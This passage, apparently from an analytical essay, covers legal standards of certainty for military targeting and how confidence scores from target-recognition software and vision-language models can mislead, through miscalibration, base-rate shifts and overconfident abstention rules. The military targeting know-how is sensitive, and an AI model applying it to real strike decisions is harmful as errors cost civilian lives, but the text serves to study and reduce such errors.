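| Military personnel, facilities or equipment where few civilians are present | Reasonable suspicion | Instinct from experience, supported by some fact the commander can state |
| Property or a place presumed to be civilian | Probable cause | Facts showing a fair probability that it has military significance |
| A person presumed to be civilian, in an area of active combat | Preponderance | Information making it more likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities |
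| A person presumed to be civilian, outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Information that excludes every other rational conclusion |

A hunch alone is never enough to justify an attack. Corn sets a higher standard for people than for property because civilians are less likely than buildings to become lawful targets, and because an attack aimed at a person always puts a life at risk. He rejects "fair probability" as the standard for people because it leaves other explanations open. For attacks far from any battlefield, he considers other scholars' proposal to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but finds that standard too vague and too tied to the courtroom.

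Only preponderance of the evidence converts directly into a number, just over 0.5. That is low for a decision to kill, since commanders who attacked 100 people at a probability of 0.51 would expect to be wrong about 49 of them. Corn calls this standard a minimum and expects the evidence to be much stronger, normally, when someone is openly fighting. The minimum matters more when an attacker identifies people from their habits over weeks, because that evidence is seldom overwhelming.

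The scale also depends on a preliminary identification, because a commander needs to know whether a vehicle is presumptively military before he can tell which standard applies. Recognition software may supply that identification, and a label of "military truck" would then lower the amount of evidence needed to confirm that the truck is military. Corn wrote before this was a practical concern, and his scale works best where uniforms or location establish the presumption independently of the software.

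### Haque's two conditions

Haque combines a fixed minimum with a standard that rises above it. An attacker must reasonably believe that the target is lawful, and in a 2017 book, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, he sets two conditions for the evidence behind that belief:

- The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected.
- The evidence must have enough weight or reliability to justify forming any belief at all, instead of suspending judgement.

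Above this minimum, the certainty required depends on the stakes. If soldiers see three armed men who are threatening nobody, they must have the highest of Haque's three levels of certainty before attacking. The middle level is enough if the men seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, and the minimum is enough if they seem about to attack a much larger number. The requirement rises quickly as the threat falls, because Haque thinks that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may go on to kill one. Soldiers who cannot reach the required certainty, or will not take the risks needed to reach it, must hold their fire.

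This rules out the attack at a probability of 0.4, however valuable the commander is. It also has some support in case law. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

A strike in Mosul on 21 September 2015 shows what the conditions add to a level of confidence. Coalition aircraft destroyed two homes belonging to the Razzo family, killing four people. Intelligence had linked the houses to a nearby building that Islamic State had used. In 95 minutes of filming over three days, a drone recorded unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, but no women or children. According to the coalition's report, this fitted the expected picture of a headquarters and gave analysts "a level of confidence".

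Haque objects in Just Security that the footage fitted a family home equally well. Probability theory supports him. New evidence multiplies the odds that a target is military by a ratio, which is the likelihood of that evidence if the target is military divided by its likelihood if the target is civilian. If men are as likely to open the gate of a family home as the gate of a headquarters, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, but the analysts became more confident after seeing this. Haque concludes that verification means looking for evidence that is inconsistent with the target being civilian.

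### The vehicle nobody looked at

The weight requirement is harder to express as a probability. Suppose a depot holds 100 vehicles, 95 military and five civilian. A crew picks one from a numbered list without looking at the vehicle itself. The probability that it is military is 0.95, yet the crew knows nothing about that vehicle except where it is parked.

A fixed threshold of 0.9 would allow the attack. The Schmitt and Schauss formula would also allow it, unless the crew valued the possible harm at 19 or more times the expected military effect. Corn's scale gives different answers depending on where the vehicle belongs on it. The headcount is a fact the commander can state, so it would probably satisfy reasonable suspicion, and it easily exceeds a fair probability. It would not meet the clear and convincing standard Corn reserves for people far from the fighting, because it cannot rule out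 that the crew has picked one of the five.

Haque's first condition seems to be met, since 95 to 5 is a clear margin. The second is harder to judge, and he does not discuss a case like this in the works cited here. Even if the headcount is perfectly reliable, it has little weight as evidence about one vehicle, because a single look would probably move the probability close to 0 or 1. If the crew had reached 0.95 by studying a radar image and intercepting the vehicle's radio, another look would probably change it much less. The headcount also fails on Haque's account of verification, because it is fully consistent with the vehicle being civilian. The better reading is that the crew should suspend judgement until somebody has looked at the vehicle.

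A respectable counterargument is that the source of a probability should not matter. If crews attack 100 targets at a true probability of 0.95, they will be wrong about five of them, and the harm to those five is the same whether the figure came from headcounts or from careful observation. The artillery fire that Corn defends also relies on something like a headcount, since it depends on where such forces usually go.

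The duty to verify resolves most of this problem, because an attacker who can check must do so, and checking is usually possible. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, cites the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, under which commanders must call for more information even if they have only slight doubt. Relying on the headcount would also justify attacking every vehicle in the depot individually, including the five that the crew knows are civilian. An attacker could still bomb the depot as a whole if it were a military objective, but would then have to count the civilian vehicles, and anyone in them, as expected harm. Calling each vehicle a separately identified target would hide that harm.

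### Whether a machine score can fail in the same way

A calibrated score can be high even when the software has identified nothing. Suppose 95 of the 100 vehicles in a depot are military, and the software did not use its camera but gave every vehicle a score of 0.95. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for that depot. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would declare all 100 vehicles military, so its detection rate and false alarm rate would both be 100%. A tester would spot the fault immediately, but an officer could not spot it from a single vehicle on a screen with 0.95 beside it.

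A real classifier could come close to this without anyone intending it. If most of the military vehicles in its training images stood behind earth banks, it might learn to base its scores on the banks. A civilian fuel lorry parked behind one would then get a high score for much the same reason as the vehicle on the numbered list.

Even a good classifier can produce a probability that combines evidence about the vehicle with evidence about its location. Suppose a classifier declares 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones to be military. In the depot, a declaration raises the probability that a vehicle is military from 95% to 99.7%. Without a declaration, the probability is still 67%, which would satisfy a preponderance test even though the only evidence from the image lowered the probability.

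Poor image quality makes the problem worse. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, gives the example of an image that might show a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. If a system resolves the ambiguity using prior assumptions about what is likely to be in that area, its final confidence score can stay high even as the image provides weaker evidence.

When a target list is drawn from stored records, its scores are probably more prone than an image classifier's to describe a group rather than an individual. A score based on a phone, an address or a circle of contacts may describe a group quite accurately without including anything that distinguishes one member from the others. An officer would need to see separately at least two things that a single score combines: what the software found in data about this particular object or person, and how common real targets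 are among those it examines.

### What people take the words to mean

No published study appears to have asked officers, lawyers or the public what probability they attach to "positive identification", although the phrase has governed American ground combat for more than two decades. One officer may take "reasonable certainty" to mean a probability of 0.7 and another 0.95.

The survey closest to this question is by Paul Lushenko and Keith Carter, who teach at American war colleges. In February 2024 they asked 283 US Army chaplains about drone strikes under a "near-certainty" or a "reasonable-certainty" standard, inside or outside a declared theatre of war. They explained near certainty as a likelihood of no civilian casualties and reasonable certainty as a likelihood of some, so the chaplains were judging expected casualties, not how sure anyone was of the target.

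Chaplains told about reasonable certainty also chose how many civilian casualties they would accept, but the lowest option was one or two, so they could not choose zero. On a five-point scale, chaplains rated strikes outside declared theatres as less legal than strikes described with no standard or location, by 0.76 points under near certainty and 0.67 under reasonable certainty. The location seems to have affected their legality ratings more than the wording of the standard did.

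Two other studies are about proportionality, the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage. Roblyer (2009) asked military officers and defence civilians to make targeting decisions. They supported an attack more when the target was more valuable and when they expected fewer civilian casualties. Whether their side was winning or losing also affected some decisions. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon tested 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings and found that their judgements responded to facts that ought to matter.

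These findings fit Schmitt's claim that attackers weigh the stakes by intuition, though neither study tested how attackers handle doubt about a target's identity. The findings also don't show that these intuitions are good. The effect of winning or losing is a reason for some caution, because the same officer could judge the same attack differently when their side is losing.

### The case for a figure and the case against

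Consistency is the strongest argument for numbers. If an analyst reports 0.7 and the order requires 0.9, both the analyst and the commander know that the target falls short. If the order requires "reasonable certainty", they can disagree about how certain that is without noticing. A force can also check numbers against outcomes, by seeing whether nine out of ten targets that its analysts rated at 0.9 were in fact lawful.

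Corn expects defined standards to help most in reviews after an attack. He cites critics of the UN's Goldstone report on Israel's 2008 operation in Gaza, who said its method for judging whether attacks were reasonable was flawed. With a stated standard, reviewers could ask whether the commander had enough information at the time, and would be less tempted to judge the attack by its result. Corn's standards are verbal, but a recorded number would make that question even easier to answer.

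Expressing reasonable certainty as a number would not necessarily help the soldier. Nasu (2025) distinguishes applying the law in operations, through training and supervision by commanders, from applying it afterwards, when outsiders evaluate what happened. An investigator has weeks to reconstruct a probability, while a soldier at a checkpoint may have a few seconds and no way to calculate one.

False precision is a problem even when staff have enough time. A probability of 0.87 may combine a classifier's score, an informant's week-old report and an analyst's guess about how far to trust each, yet it looks like a measurement. Adding values to the formula makes this worse. In the example where the man in the building is probably a civilian, raising the value placed on the harm from 5 to 10 brings the right side of the formula to 5.4 and reverses the answer, although nothing about the target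 has changed. There is no way to measure which of the two values is right.

A required figure could also create pressure to reach it. An analyst who knows that a strike requires 0.9 has an obvious reason to raise an estimate of 0.88, and a commander who has 0.9 may see no reason to order another look. How often this would happen is unknown, but in the Razzo case ambiguous footage added confidence even without a number to aim for. Schmitt mentions an opposite worry among his colleagues, that formal language about presumptions will make troops too cautious. A numerical rule might also do that, particularly for soldiers who cannot produce the number.

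These objections apply most strongly to relying on a probability alone. A rule could set a minimum probability and also require the staff to record at least one observation of the target itself that would be unlikely if it were civilian. The vehicle on the numbered list would fail that rule at 0.95, and the Razzo homes would fail it at any score. The extra requirement is a small burden when a drone can stay overhead for another hour. It is a much larger one in air defence, where the crew may have only a radar track and less than a minute to find a second piece of evidence.

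## What a confidence score means

A rule that requires a minimum probability works only if the confidence score displayed for a vehicle is a probability. A neural network gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, but the calculation does not ensure that the score matches how often such answers are right. Engineers have to establish that match by testing, and it may no longer hold when the sensor, the scenery or the share of real targets changes.

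### How a network produces the number

A radar image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights learned in training, adds them up and passes the results on. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. A larger logit means that the image fits that class better. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into scores:

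pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1. The system reports the class with the highest score and gives that score as its confidence. The table shows the calculation for a network with three classes and invented logits.

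| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.949 |
| Fuel truck | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.047 |
| Tank | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.004 |

The launcher's score of 0.95 is its share of a total across the three classes, so it only measures how well the image fits the launcher class relative to the other two. If every logit were ten lower, the launcher would still score 0.95, although the image would fit all three classes much worse. The network has no class for ambulances, but an image of one would still get three scores that add up to 1. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) notes that networks can be so overconfident about unfamiliar vehicles that their outputs look the same as those for real targets.

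Training tends to push the scores up. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. For an image of a launcher, a launcher score of 0.95 gives a penalty of 0.051, and a score of 0.998 gives 0.002. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the algorithm can still reduce the penalty by making the logits larger. Doubling the logits in the table raises the launcher's score from 0.95 to 0.998 without adding any information about the vehicle.

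*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed how overconfident the networks of the time had become. The average confidence of a five-layer network of 1990s design was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Late in training, the larger network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on its predicted probabilities for those images increased. Its accuracy had improved while its probabilities had become less realistic. Deeper and wider networks tended to be more overconfident, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that size was the cause.

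### Checking scores against outcomes

Perfect calibration has to hold at every score, but testers cannot check each exact score because few answers share one. Instead, they group answers into score bands and plot the share of correct answers in each band against the band's average score. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, the points for a calibrated system lie along the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

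Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Testers take the size of the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, weight it by the band's share of the answers and add up the results. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented answers.

| Score band | Answers | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
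| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | **0.112** |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.11. The last band matters most for a force that attacks only when the score is above 0.9. The scores in that band imply about 20 mistakes in 500 answers, but 80 of the answers are wrong.

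Because ECE is an average, it can hide a band in which scores are far from the actual accuracy. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested three networks on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. One network had an excellent ECE of 0.011, yet in its worst band the score and the accuracy differed by 66 percentage points. That band must have held very few images, since the average stayed so low, but an officer could still be given a score from it.

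A low ECE also does not show that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The software that gave every vehicle in the depot a score of 0.95 had an ECE of zero. Testers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores separate them no better than chance.

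### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for overconfidence uses a single number, the temperature T:

1. Engineers freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change.
2. They run it on labelled images that it did not train on, called a validation set, and save the logits.
3. They divide every logit by T and apply softmax again.
4. They search for the T that gives the lowest penalty on the validation set, using the same negative logarithm as in training.
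5. They use that T for every later image.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, the logits in the first table become 2.5, 1 and −0.25, and the launcher's score falls from 0.95 to 0.78. A very high T would give all three classes nearly equal scores, while a T close to 0 would push the top score towards 1. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the network's labels and accuracy stay the same.

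This simple method can work well. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and it cut the network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method is still in use. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a network for sensing with radio signals, reports reductions of 45–70% on four datasets.

Temperature scaling cannot help a system tell launchers from trucks. In a two-class system with T = 2, a threshold of 0.9 on the scaled scores selects the same vehicles as a threshold of 0.988 on the raw ones. A rule that set the threshold at 0.9 would therefore permit different attacks before and after scaling. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a confidence threshold cannot serve as a requirement without precise calibration. The requirement should limit the wrong answers that get through and set how many correct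 ones the system must keep. Engineers should find a new threshold each time they retrain the network.

The repair also assumes that later images will resemble the validation set. Lee and Kim trained their networks on radar images taken at one downward angle and tested them at two others, and temperature scaling did little good:

| Network | Test accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
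| Standard convolutional | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| All-convolutional | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18 | not listed here | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The first network got worse because it had classified every validation image correctly. There were no mistakes for which high confidence would be penalised, so the search kept lowering T until it reached about 0.03. At that temperature, an image whose two leading logits differ by only 0.1 goes from nearly even odds to a score of about 0.96. The second network had also been almost perfect in training and validation, so its validation results gave little indication that it would misclassify nearly a quarter of the test images. Lee and Kim's more elaborate correction reduced the second network's ECE to 0.085, a real improvement but still a large error for a system that proposes targets.

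### Scores on new terrain and from new sensors

Target recognition researchers long neglected confidence. *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, from Sandia National Laboratories in 2003, said that researchers had generally "overlooked or ignored" the need for a reliability estimate with each declaration. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) still found that deep learning classifiers generally lack confidence estimates that reflect their performance. They calibrated radar classifiers using only a small number of real radar images, and tested them with and without vehicles from outside the training classes.

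Chakravarthy and colleagues then used the calibrated scores to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes that should omit the true class no more often than an error rate the user chooses. With an error rate of 10%, the list for a clear image might contain only "launcher", while the list for a blurred image might be "launcher or fuel truck". From the second list, an officer can see that the target may be a fuel truck, which is the confusion that matters. The 10% is an average over all images, though, so the error rate for blurred images alone could be much higher.

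A well-known military example of miscalibration comes from a US Air Force test disclosed in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, although its confidence was 90%. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

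These are round figures from a general, given without the number of images tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the drop in accuracy. But a drop that large is plausible. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network was 97% accurate on held-out images from its training scenes and 23% accurate in new scenes. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 83–89% at the radar angles used in training, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. If a network's scores stayed at 0.97 while its accuracy fell to 23%, its ECE would be about 0.74.

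Shaya also found one reason for the drop, which is that a network can identify vehicles from the ground around them. On MSTAR, a network trained and tested with the vehicle blanked out still picked the correct vehicle out of ten 73% of the time. The earlier example of military vehicles parked behind earth banks was invented, but the problem is real. A confidence score based on the background can be well calibrated where engineers collected the images and misleading everywhere else.

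Engineers could recalibrate the scores for the new conditions, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, notes that this is difficult without labelled images from those conditions. In wartime, these would be pictures from enemy territory in which somebody had confirmed what each vehicle was. Recalibration also corrects only the scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved a detector's calibration, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

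Sometimes calibration appears to improve because the system is labelling less. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues studied vision software for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots. On simulated images of an arena, one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.448. On photographs of the real arena, its ECE fell to 0.035, and 98.5% of the labels that could be scored were right. But the share of pixels it labelled had also fallen, from 6.0% to 1.0%, and the ECE calculation excluded unlabelled pixels. A launcher recogniser could get an equally good ECE by identifying ten launchers parked in the open and missing another 90.

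A temperature fitted on the simulated images then raised this model's ECE on the photographs to 0.642, because it lowered the scores of identifications that were now almost always right. A different correction worked on the photographs for the study's second model, reducing its ECE from 0.403 to 0.071. The test used only 72 photographs of one arena, so it can't reliably show how often corrections carry over from simulated to real images, but it does show that a force would have to check each one on real images.

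Errors can also arise when one system passes a score to another. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026), which describes a simulated drone-tracking system, distinguishes the probability that a target is present in one small cell of the sensor's view from the probability that a whole track is real. A system that treats the first probability as the second when combining reports over time will be overconfident, especially where several drones are close together. A staff that sees many feeds on one map needs to know what each number refers to.

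### Confidence in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question, and answers in text. If a user asks how sure it is, it will usually write a number, which is generated text like the rest of its answer. The model also computes a softmax probability for each word or word fragment it writes, but the user may never see those probabilities.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident, often with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25. On one benchmark of questions about images, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.321, while its o3, which could work with images as it reasoned, had an ECE of 0.047. On a set of visual mathematics problems, o3's ECE was 0.242, about five times as high. Newer models have replaced both, so the levels are out of date, but the difference between o3's results is still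 a useful warning that calibration can vary between tasks.

Poor images can make a model's stated confidence useless. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and then degraded the photographs. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on the clean photographs and 22% of the time on the darkest, slightly worse than guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. On the clean photographs, the stated confidence had a low ECE because the model was nearly always right, but its AUROC was 0.49, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

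The probabilities of the words in the model's answer were much more useful, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. They too failed on the darkest photographs, where their average fell by 0.06 while accuracy fell by 0.77. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model sees the picture, since no threshold on either number would have caught the failure. The study used very small models and photographs of food, so it cannot establish how a military system would behave at night, but it is a good reason to test one in the dark.

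Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence does not necessarily make its confidence depend on the evidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidences for what it sees in the image and for its reasoning, then combines them into a single score that is closer to the lower one. For example, confidences of 0.4 and 0.9 produce 0.55. Separating them is sensible because an officer would want to know which of the two was low.

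But Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that the confidence of a model trained this way depended surprisingly little on its own description of the image. They replaced the model's written description of each picture with a different one and measured how much its confidence changed. The change was negligible in about 40% of comparisons before calibration training and in 82–90% after it. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the reasoning did not consistently lower the confidence that followed, and hiding all of the reasoning produced higher confidence than hiding three quarters of it.

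The tests used mathematical problems, and a larger version of the calibrated model had a fairly low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.081. A model can achieve that by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its work on any particular question. If such a model wrote that a vehicle had launch rails and gave a confidence of 0.9, an officer could not assume that the launch rails were the reason for the 0.9.

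### Correcting for the base rate

Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a test set can be badly wrong in a place with fewer targets. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = (d × b) / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

The top line is the share of all vehicles that are launchers and that the system declares. The bottom line adds the other vehicles that it wrongly declares. Take a system with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, better than the one in the opening example, and let it examine 10,000 vehicles:

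| Launchers present | Right declarations | Wrong declarations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |

Suppose a recognition system scans 100 launchers and 9,900 harmless vehicles. If it correctly identifies 95% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the harmless vehicles for launchers, it makes 95 correct declarations and 99 false ones, so a declaration is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

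Individual scores need the same correction, which is easiest to make with odds. Suppose engineers calibrated a score of 0.95 on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. The score implies odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher. The odds were 1 to 1 before anyone looked at the image, so the image multiplied them by 19. In a district where launchers are 1% of the vehicles, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

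The corrected odds are the odds implied by the score, multiplied by the odds of a target in the field and divided by the odds of a target in the test set. If half the vehicles in the test set are launchers, a score of 0.95 means an 83% chance that a vehicle is a launcher where launchers are 20% of the vehicles, 50% where they are 5%, and about 2% where they are 0.1%. The score would have to be 0.9989 to mean a 90% chance in the district where launchers are 1%. About one answer in 900 with that score should be wrong on the test set, so testers would need about 9,000 such answers to see ten mistakes.

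Temperature scaling cannot correct for the base rate. It never changes which class scores highest, so in a two-class system it cannot lower a launcher's score from 0.95 to below 0.5. The correction is to subtract a fixed amount, about 4.6 in this example, from the gap between the two logits. Engineers may have to do this as well as fit a temperature.

Public test sets can differ from field conditions even more than an evenly split test set does. Every MSTAR test image in the usual setup shows one of the ten vehicles in the network's classes, so the test never includes an empty patch of ground or an ambulance. In a working system, the mix that reaches the classifier also depends on the earlier prescreening and discrimination stages. If those stages let more clutter through after a change of terrain, the meaning of the classifier's scores changes even if the number of launchers stays the same.

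The correction assumes that the launchers and other vehicles in the field look like those in the test. A district full of long civilian trucks might raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. With 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the system would then make 297 wrong declarations and 95 correct ones, and its precision would be 24% instead of 49%.

### Why nobody knows the base rate in war

A staff would have to identify the vehicles in a district to know what share of them are launchers, and identifying them is the job it wants the software to do. An intelligence estimate of the enemy's total stock is little help because it does not show how many launchers are in the district today or how many civilian trucks are parked around them.

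The staff could try to estimate the base rate, b, from the number of declarations. If q is the share of vehicles that the system declares, then b = (q − f) / (d − f). With 194 declarations among 10,000 vehicles and the rates above, this gives the correct base rate of 1%. Doctors can use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The answer is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is 1.5%, the same 194 declarations imply about 47 launchers and a precision of 23%. If it is 2%, false alarms alone would account for all 194. A force would need to know its false alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point in enemy territory, where it cannot easily check what each declared vehicle was.

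The base rate also changes during a campaign, partly because strikes destroy targets. Suppose strikes destroy 80 of the 100 launchers and the 9,900 other vehicles remain. The system would now make 19 correct declarations and 99 wrong ones, so its precision would fall from 49% to 16% without any change in the software. A commander who came to trust its declarations in the first week would be relying on much less reliable ones by the end. The enemy can also lower the base rate by hiding launchers or moving them among civilian traffic. Civilians fleeing the district would raise it, unless they left in convoys that passed the sensor.

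A force can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. If reports place launchers on one road, searching only that road produces more correct declarations for each wrong one. But the staff must not count the reports twice. Suppose launchers are 1% of the vehicles in the district, and the reports make the odds that a vehicle on that road is a launcher ten times higher. If an image then multiplies those odds by 19, the probability is 66%. If the software has already used the reports in its score and the staff add them again, they get 95% instead.

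A display could give a range instead of a single score to show how much the probability of a correct identification depends on the base rate. If the staff can say only that launchers make up between 0.5% and 5% of the vehicles in a district, a score of 0.95 calibrated on the half-and-half test set means a 9% to 50% chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

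## When the system declines to decide

A score that could mean anything from a 9% to a 50% chance that an object is a launcher justifies neither "target" nor "not a target". In such cases the software can abstain, which is a third output. Abstaining reduces the mistakes among the answers the software gives, but it also means the software gives fewer answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Both depend on the threshold. The table reuses the 1,000 invented answers from the earlier calculation of expected calibration error, but the system now abstains when its top score is below the threshold.

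| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 257 | 100% | 25.7% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 217 | 90% | 24.1% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 175 | 80% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 140 | 70% | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 80 | 50% | 16.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 177 wrong answers, but it also withholds 323 right ones. The tradeoff is worse when scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. In the depot where every vehicle scored 0.95, any threshold would accept all the answers or none.

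An abstention can also carry information. Suppose a system abstains on 60 of 200 launchers and 80 of 800 other vehicles. Launchers then make up 43% of the unidentified vehicles, although they are only 20% of all vehicles. An officer who knew this would see that the unidentified vehicles deserve a second look, but also that most of them are not launchers. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, develops measures similar to precision for systems that can also answer "Unknown".

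### Abstention as a design choice

Kerns wrote his thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, where Kenneth Bauer supervised a series of students working on non-declaration in the 2000s. The students built on a rule from the computer scientist C. K. Chow, under which a classifier abstains whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a single threshold. Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact, but when they are estimates, a separate threshold for each class can do better, according to work by Fumera and colleagues described in Turnbaugh's *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (2009). For example, a network that is overconfident about launchers but not about tanks needs a higher threshold for launchers.

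In *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, Laine (2005) used software that scores how likely each vehicle is to be hostile and abstains if the score falls inside a set window. With the window centred at 0.6 and a half-width of 0.15, the software calls a vehicle hostile above 0.75 and not hostile below 0.45. Raising the centre reduces false alarms but increases misses, while widening the window usually reduces both but leaves more vehicles undecided.

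Turnbaugh argued that in most hard cases two classes are nearly tied, so his rule tests the gap between the two highest scores. The software abstains if that gap is less than a chosen percentage of the range from the highest score to the lowest. In his example, the two highest scores are 0.48 and 0.42 and the lowest is 0.01, so the gap is 0.06 and the range is 0.47. At 10%, the gap must be at least 0.047, so the software declares. At 20%, it must be at least 0.094, so the software abstains. The rule can still fail on an unfamiliar vehicle that happens to resemble one class much more than the others.

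Engineers can calculate how wide to make the abstention region, the range of scores in which the system declines to decide, if they know how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, point out that the harm from confusing hostile and friendly vehicles is difficult to quantify. In their method, the decision-maker sets limits instead, such as a maximum error rate and a maximum share of cases left undeclared. A computer then searches combinations of the region's centre, its width and the rule for merging sensors. It discards those that break a limit and picks the one that correctly declares targets at the highest rate, taking account of the time needed.

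Laine and Bauer applied this to two channels of radar data on ten ground vehicles. Laine's earlier analysis had found that performance depended on the number of looks, the base rate, the amount of abstention allowed and the acceptable error rates. Setting limits still involves weighing errors against coverage, since a commander who permits 2% errors to get 80% coverage has implicitly judged that the coverage is worth the errors. But most commanders would probably find a limit easier to state and defend than an explicit weighting of the two.

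Some systems meet the limits at only a few threshold settings. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, compared a classifier that treats successive looks as a sequence with one that matches each look to stored templates. In some cases, 25% of the possible threshold settings met every limit for the sequence classifier, compared with 1% for the template classifier. A small adjustment to the template classifier's thresholds in the field could therefore easily break a limit.

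Turnbaugh's results without abstention show the errors a system can make when it is forced to choose. He tested software on 3,600 radar profiles of ten vehicles, five classed as hostile and five as friendly. The software confused the two sides in 9–14% of cases, depending on its settings and how it combined two radar channels. Even the version with the fewest such errors labelled as hostile 119 of 1,080 profiles (11%) of trucks listed as civilian.

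Turnbaugh's limit on "critical errors" applies to the combined total of hostile vehicles called friendly and friendly or civilian vehicles called hostile. A system could therefore stay within the limit even if nearly all its critical errors were of the second type. A force trying to prevent false attacks should set a separate limit for those errors.

He also compared tuning the settings for each radar channel separately, before combining the channels, with tuning them for the combined answer. Tuning for the combined answer was more accurate in the forced-choice tests, by an average of 9 percentage points over 30 repeats. With abstention allowed, the average difference was 15 points. An abstention threshold that suits one sensor may therefore be a poor choice for a system with two.

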